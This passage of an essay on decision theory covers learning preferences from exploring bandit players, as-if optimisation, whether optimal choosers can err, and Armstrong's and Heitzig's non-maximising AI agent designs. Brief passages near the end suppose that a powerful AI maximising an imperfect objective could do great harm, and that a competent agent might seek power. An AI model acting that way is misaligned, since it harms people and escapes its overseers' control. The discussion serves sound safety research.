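Suppose our player makes four plays in each of many casinos and follows the best policy. They choose New on every first play, half of the second plays, a third of the third plays and a quarter of the fourth plays, which is 52% of all plays. An observer who assumes a softmax rule with a weight of 0.1 will infer that the player values a play of New at 0.008 more than a play of Known.

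The player has no taste for New, but since New pays 0.1 less on average, the observer concludes that they have one worth 0.108 per play. If a casino allowed only one play, the observer would expect the player to choose New 52% of the time, but the player would always choose Known. A friend who relied on this inference to choose for the player would pick New, and the player would get 0.1 fewer payouts on average.

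The same assumption can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose that in one casino New pays 90% of the time but fails on the first play, and the player switches to Known for the remaining three plays. An observer who knows New's true rate, and thinks the player does too, might infer that the player dislikes New by at least 0.3 per play. In fact the player thinks New pays a third of the time, and would return to it if told the true rate.

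To avoid both mistakes, the observer has to model the player's beliefs and how results change them. The observer can then learn more from the player's choices. In a four-play game, for example, an observer who sees the player choose New and then Known can work out that New failed, even if the payout was hidden.

### What an exploring player reveals

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies how much an observer can learn in this way. The observer sees which machine a player chooses on each play, but not what it pays, and tries to estimate each machine's average payout.

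If a player has finished learning and always chooses Known, we can infer that they think New is worse, but not by how much. While a player is still learning, how long they keep trying New may reveal the size of the difference.

Consider again the player who uses upper confidence bounds and tries New 52 times in 10,000 plays, although it never pays. The observer knows this rule and also knows that Known pays 0.6 and gets no bonus. The last try is play 9,702. Just before that play, New's bonus is

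$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 9702}{51}} \approx 0.600.$$

The player has only just gone back to New, so New's average plus the bonus must have only just passed Known's 0.6. The observer can therefore infer that New's average is about 0 without seeing any payouts. If New paid out 30% of the time, the same player would try it about 200 times.

Guo and colleagues' general method estimates the difference between the average payouts of the best machine and another machine. It uses the difference between the two machines' bonuses the last time the player tries the other machine before going back to the best one. For players who try all the machines in turn and drop one when it falls far enough behind, the method uses the width of the player's margin of error when they drop it.

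They also proved a limit that applies to every method and every kind of player. If the player tries a machine $n$ times on average, an observer can't guarantee an average error smaller than about $1/(16\sqrt{n})$. Their own estimates come close to this rate, so the observer does almost as well as someone who saw the payouts and averaged them. For the error to be ten times smaller, the player has to try the machine about a hundred times as often. A player who rarely tries bad machines is therefore harder to learn from, and the worst machines are the hardest to assess because the player abandons them soonest.

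Some players explore a lot and still reveal almost nothing about the payouts. For example, a player might choose at random for a fixed number of plays and then commit to the machine with the best record. Neither the random choices nor their number depends on the payouts, so the observer can't tell whether that machine did slightly better than the others or much better.

Guo and colleagues also tested their method on simulations based partly on real battery-charging experiments. They could estimate how long a battery would last under each of 20 charging methods from the order of the experiments alone, and the estimates improved as the sequence got longer.

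None of this contradicts Mindermann and Armstrong, because Guo and colleagues' observer knows the player's learning rule, which serves as a normative assumption. A player who hated payouts and followed the same rule with its signs reversed would make the same choices, and the observer would infer the opposite of that player's preferences. If the observer knows the general form of the rule but not the size of its bonus, they can still estimate relative differences, such as that one machine falls short of the best by twice as much as another.

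An observer can realistically know the rule when the player is software that somebody chose for an experiment, but this is much less realistic when the player is a person. Guo and colleagues leave the study of players who randomise to future work, and they note that people are known to randomise in games like these.

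## What does decision theory gain and lose by calling every choice optimal?

An observer who finds an objective that fits a player's choices can describe those choices as optimal. This description has advantages, but it can leave us unable to say that anyone has ever chosen badly.

### One unit for every reason

The main advantage is that we can weigh very different reasons against each other. Suppose our player has four plays and is considering New for the first. Choosing New lowers the average payout of that play by 0.1, but what the player learns from it is worth 0.133. If working this out takes effort worth 0.02, the player still gains about 0.013. If it takes effort worth 0.05, the player would do better to play Known without thinking about it. With separate theories of planning, learning and the effort of deciding, we couldn't add these numbers up.

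We can also explain different behaviour with the same objective. The bird that needs ten units of food takes the risky patch, and the bird that needs seven takes the safe one. Both are maximising their chance of surviving the night, though they might seem to differ in temperament.

A common unit also has a drawback. *As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) points out that the usual utility functions let enough of one thing make up for the loss of almost any amount of another. If ice cream and time with your grandmother both appear in such a function, some quantity of ice cream will compensate you for hardly ever seeing her.

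People often reject an option that fails one requirement, whatever its other merits. A house buyer may refuse to look at anything under 2,000 square feet, however cheap it is. This saves a lot of work, since comparing every pair of twenty houses on ten features would take 1,900 comparisons. A utility function could reproduce the buyer's limit with a huge penalty for small houses, so the limit is a problem only for the usual utility functions, in which a low enough price makes up for small size.

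### Choosing as if

Birds don't calculate their chances of survival, and most people don't calculate expected utilities, but the usual justification for optimising explanations is that they behave as if they did. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of such explanations in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay, reports that people still disagree about how to interpret it.

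One of Friedman's examples was the leaves on a tree, which grow roughly where they would if each leaf tried to get as much sunlight as possible, given the positions of its neighbours. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side, but less so if something shades that side. Friedman thought it didn't matter that leaves can't try to do anything, because we should judge a hypothesis by whether its predictions are accurate enough for our purposes, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

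He applied the same reasoning to firms. A firm might set its prices by habit or even at random, but it probably wouldn't stay in business if the results were far from the most profitable ones. So this defence allows for an agent that guesses or follows rules of thumb, as long as the results are close to what a maximiser would achieve.

Friedman added that a hypothesis must specify the circumstances in which it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather. Suppose a casino always puts its best machine by the door. A player who always takes the machine nearest the door will choose as if they wanted payouts and knew the odds. If the casino moves its best machine elsewhere, that description will fail, but "takes the machine nearest the door" will still be accurate.

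This defence doesn't extend to an indicator utility, which makes no predictions for us to check.

Berg and Gigerenzer object that as-if models ignore how people actually choose, which can lead to bad advice. According to them, baseball players catch a high ball by using a "gaze heuristic". Once the ball is high enough, the player runs in a way that keeps the angle between player and ball nearly constant, which brings the player to the ball. An as-if model could instead describe players as calculating the landing place from the ball's speed, its spin and the wind, even though they often run backwards first and then forwards, and experts are bad at pointing to where the ball will land.

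Someone who took the as-if model seriously might put a screen in the outfield to show the wind speed and the ball's spin. The gaze heuristic suggests that players need good eyesight and fast legs. Friedman could reply that the as-if model is a bad one because it wrongly predicts where players will run. That seems fair, but the example still shows that two models can make the same predictions about who catches the ball and imply different ways to help players catch it.

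Adding terms to a utility function can make it fit better without making it a better description of how people choose. Cumulative prospect theory, which adjusts the probabilities and the prizes before averaging, has five adjustable numbers. When researchers chose those numbers to fit a set of 100 pairs of gambles, the theory matched the majority's choice in 99% of them. With numbers estimated in an earlier study, it predicted only 75% of majority choices. A rule that has no adjustable numbers and compares gambles one feature at a time predicted 85%. Gigerenzer helped develop that rule, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the fall from 99% to 75% doesn't depend on the comparison with it.

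### Can an optimal chooser make a mistake?

Suppose New has failed once and the player spends the last coin on it anyway. New now has an average chance of one third of paying, and Known has a chance of 0.6, so the player gives up an expected 0.267. We can call this a mistake, or we can say that the player gets a utility of 1 for making exactly this choice. On the second description, the player has nothing to regret, and neither advice nor practice could help the player choose better.

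This conclusion follows only if we choose the utility function after seeing the choice. If we fix it beforehand, an unusual taste changes which choices are mistakes, but some choices are still mistakes. Suppose the player gets a bonus of 0.15 for the first play of New. Playing New with the last coin is still a mistake, because the player has already had the bonus. But if the player had one play left and hadn't tried New, choosing Known would now be a mistake.

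Even an agent with an indicator utility can make mistakes if we fix the function in advance. Suppose a player resolves to play New until it fails and then go home, and cares only about keeping to this plan. If the player stays after a loss, their utility is 0. We can call staying optimal only by switching to a new function that gives it 1.

Advice can also help an agent whose choice was optimal in the ordinary sense, meaning the best it could make given what it knew or could reasonably work out. A player who leaves New after one loss is right on the evidence, but would gain from hearing that New pays 90% of the time. A seller who accepts any offer above 0.7, because working out a better figure would take more effort than it is worth, gains about 0.017 if someone tells them for free that the best figure is 0.8. Advice is useless only if the agent's utility depends on the action itself, whatever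 its results.

People sometimes decide that they have made a mistake. Savage made the popular pair of choices between Allais's lotteries, then thought it over, changed his answer to fit expected utility, and regarded his original choice as an error. An observer could find one utility function for his first answers and another for his revised ones, but would then have to say that Savage's tastes had changed, when Savage thought he had corrected himself.

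Someone who breaks the axioms is not necessarily making a mistake, either. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that economists often assume otherwise without checking whether breaking the axioms leaves people worse off. In 2010 they knew of almost no evidence that such people earn less, die younger or are less happy. In their own research with colleagues, people who violated expected utility earned more in experiments, and non-Bayesians had more accurate beliefs about a medical test than people whose beliefs fitted Bayes's rule perfectly.

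The result about earnings is hard to interpret because an expected-utility maximiser who dislikes risk will also give up some average earnings on purpose. But Berg and Gigerenzer are right that we need evidence of harm, and the axioms alone don't provide it.

Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, answers the broader charge that the economic theory of choice consists of tautologies. He argues that the theory has content partly because it separates what agents want from what they can get. For example, if you prefer an apple to a pear, your preference shouldn't reverse when a peach becomes available.

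Mongin also discusses what Elster called adaptive preferences, where this separation fails. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they aren't ripe. If we let an agent's preferences change to suit whatever it can get, we will always find that it has the best option available. We can then no longer use the theory to distinguish a fox that has what it wants from one that has stopped wanting grapes because it can't reach them.

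### Offering to remove the randomness

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and each takes the better one 80% of the time. One makes errors, and the other values the mixture itself. We can sometimes tell whether an agent regards its behaviour as a mistake by offering to prevent it, as with the button that always picks the better machine.

A device that always picks the better option is worth 0.2 per choice to the agent that makes errors. If the other agent has an entropy bonus with a weight of about 0.72, it should accept a loss of up to 0.16 per choice to avoid the device.

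We may not learn much from one offer, because the agents may also respond to it randomly. Suppose the first agent makes errors of the same size when it compares the totals with and without the device, and the second also values variety in this decision. Their answers then depend on how many choices the device would control.

| Choices the device controls | Agent that makes errors accepts | Agent that values the mixture accepts |
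|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 44% |
| 10 | 94% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost always | Almost never |

For a single choice, the two agents give similar answers. For a hundred, one answer is enough to tell them apart.

If an agent still has something to learn, refusing the device isn't evidence that it likes randomness, because the device may stop it from exploring. With four plays left, a player who plans ahead should refuse a device that always picks the machine with the higher average payout, since it would lower their total from 2.433 to 2.400. This is true even though the player doesn't care about variety and never chooses at random.

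At least some people would probably refuse, since 29% of the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment paid to have a coin choose for them. The answer can also depend on when we ask. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, but once he heard them, he begged the crew to untie him.

### When would an agent stay as it is?

Some AI researchers have argued that almost any agent that can rewrite its own program would turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a class of exceptions. These agents care about the average value of something, without always wanting it higher or always wanting it lower.

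In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. One of them, chosen at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two. The agent wants its average value, calculated before it knows which action will be unavailable, to be between 4 and 6. It has eight fixed policies.

| Choice between 0 and 5 | Choice between 5 and 10 | Choice between 10 and 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
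| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Only the top two policies in the table meet the agent's goal, and both are circular. Choosing at random would also average 5. But an expected-utility maximiser that finds random choice acceptable must be indifferent between all the options, so it would accept every policy in the table, whereas this agent rejects six.

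The agent therefore has a reason not to become a maximiser of the average, which would give it 8.33. A satisficer that wants an average of at least 4 has no such reason, because any higher average, including 8.33, also meets its goal. That goal allows it to become a maximiser but doesn't require it to.

Armstrong doesn't claim that his agents will keep their original rules. They may change them, but not to a maximiser's. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent can wait until it knows which action is unavailable, it can take 5 when that is on offer and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, waiting is risky, because the agent may be left with 0 and 4, and no mixture of those averages more than 4. It should instead commit in advance to one of the circular policies, which still average 5.

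Such an agent may also avoid free information. The discussion below Armstrong's post gives the example of an agent that wants to believe something is between 40% and 60% likely. If its estimate is already in that range, it shouldn't watch a video that would settle the question.

A target alone doesn't produce this behaviour. The gambler who needs \$100 by morning also has one, but values each possible outcome and then averages those values, which is ordinary expected utility. Armstrong's agent averages the outcomes first and then values the average.

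### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

The researcher Jobst Heitzig wants to build agents that don't maximise. He doubts that anyone can define human welfare precisely enough to use it as an objective, and he thinks a powerful agent that maximised an imperfect substitute could do great harm.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the simplest agent his group has designed. The agent's goal, or "aspiration", is to make the average of some quantity equal to a given number. In the group's example, the agent shops for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport, which arrives in time on two days out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its aspiration is an average of 2.5 apples.

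1. The agent works out the lowest and highest average it could get from each action. These are 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home.
2. For each action, it sets a new target as close to 2.5 as that action allows. The targets are 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than 2.5 and one whose target is no lower.
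4. It chooses between them with probabilities that make the average right. If it has picked staying at home and walking, it walks five times in six and buys three apples.
5. It adjusts its target to what happens next. If it takes public transport and reaches the market, it aims for 3.75 apples, to make up for the days when it comes home with none.

A satisficer that wanted at least 2.5 apples could walk to the market every time and buy six. Heitzig's agent can't do this because its average would be too high. Armstrong's reasoning therefore applies to it, and it has no reason to become a maximiser.

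However, an exact average doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour. Heitzig's group points out that an agent could reach its target by maximising some of the time and minimising the rest. If its task were to return the global temperature to an earlier level, it might choose at random between causing an ice age and runaway warming. The group is therefore working on separate safety criteria for choosing between actions.

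When Heitzig published his research plan, one reader replied that the idea of an agent that isn't optimising anything is incoherent. The reader argued that some utility function describes the goal of any agent that won't trade in circles and end up with less. The reader asked whether an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible, but pauses for one second in every hundred, would count as a non-optimiser.

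Heitzig replied that we can always find a function that fits an agent's behaviour, but that this is trivial. His group's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* defines a maximiser by how it chooses, as an agent that takes an objective function, searches for the action with the highest expected value, and performs it. A footnote explains that without this condition every agent would be a maximiser. The group wants to avoid the search because of the extreme actions it might find.

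Heitzig and the reader partly mean different things by "optimise", since the reader is describing behaviour and Heitzig is describing how an agent produces it. We could settle the paperclip question by offering to remove the agent's pause. If the agent accepts, it is a maximiser with a handicap. If it refuses, and not because the pause helps it make more paperclips, it wants something besides paperclips.

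Another reader thought the real danger was a highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it maximises. Heitzig agreed that seeking power would also be useful to an agent that doesn't maximise, but said he had yet to see a formal argument that this agent would be as likely to seek power as a maximiser would be.

### Preferences with gaps

The reader's argument also assumes that an agent must have a utility function to avoid losing out through its trades. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that this is false, because the agent's preferences may be incomplete.

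In one of Thornley's examples, you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. But you may still have no preference after the dollar is added, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though you prefer the egg with the dollar.

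Mongin had also said that completeness has nothing to do with consistency. Thornley asks whether incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album in exchange for both. You may accept, since you don't prefer what you have to the album. They then offer you the egg alone for the album, and if you accept again, you have lost a dollar and gained nothing.

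Thornley points out that your preferences allow these swaps but don't require both. You can avoid the loss by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would keep the album. He shows that this policy never makes you act against your preferences, provided your strict preferences are transitive, you know which trades are coming, and you can plan ahead.

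Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. The theorems people cite either don't involve losses, concern only beliefs, or assume completeness.

Rohin Shah, who came up with the twitching robot, replied with his own theorem. If an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't be circular. He acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem, but said that ruling out circular preferences isn't enough to give the agent a utility function.

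Shah also thought Thornley's objection restated an old one, because people had already pointed out that coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have preferences at all. By the end, they agreed about what the theorems say and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

If we assume that an agent with a gap is indifferent, we will wrongly expect an extra dollar to decide its choice. An agent that makes large random errors when it compares the egg and the album might also ignore the dollar, but we can tell these agents apart by offering them the two swaps. Suppose each agent accepts a swap half the time unless a rule forbids it. The error-prone agent will end up with the egg alone about a quarter of the time, while the agent that follows Thornley's policy never will if it remembers what it has turned down.

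We can still write down an indicator utility for Thornley's agent, but we already know from its incomplete preferences and its policy which trades it will refuse.
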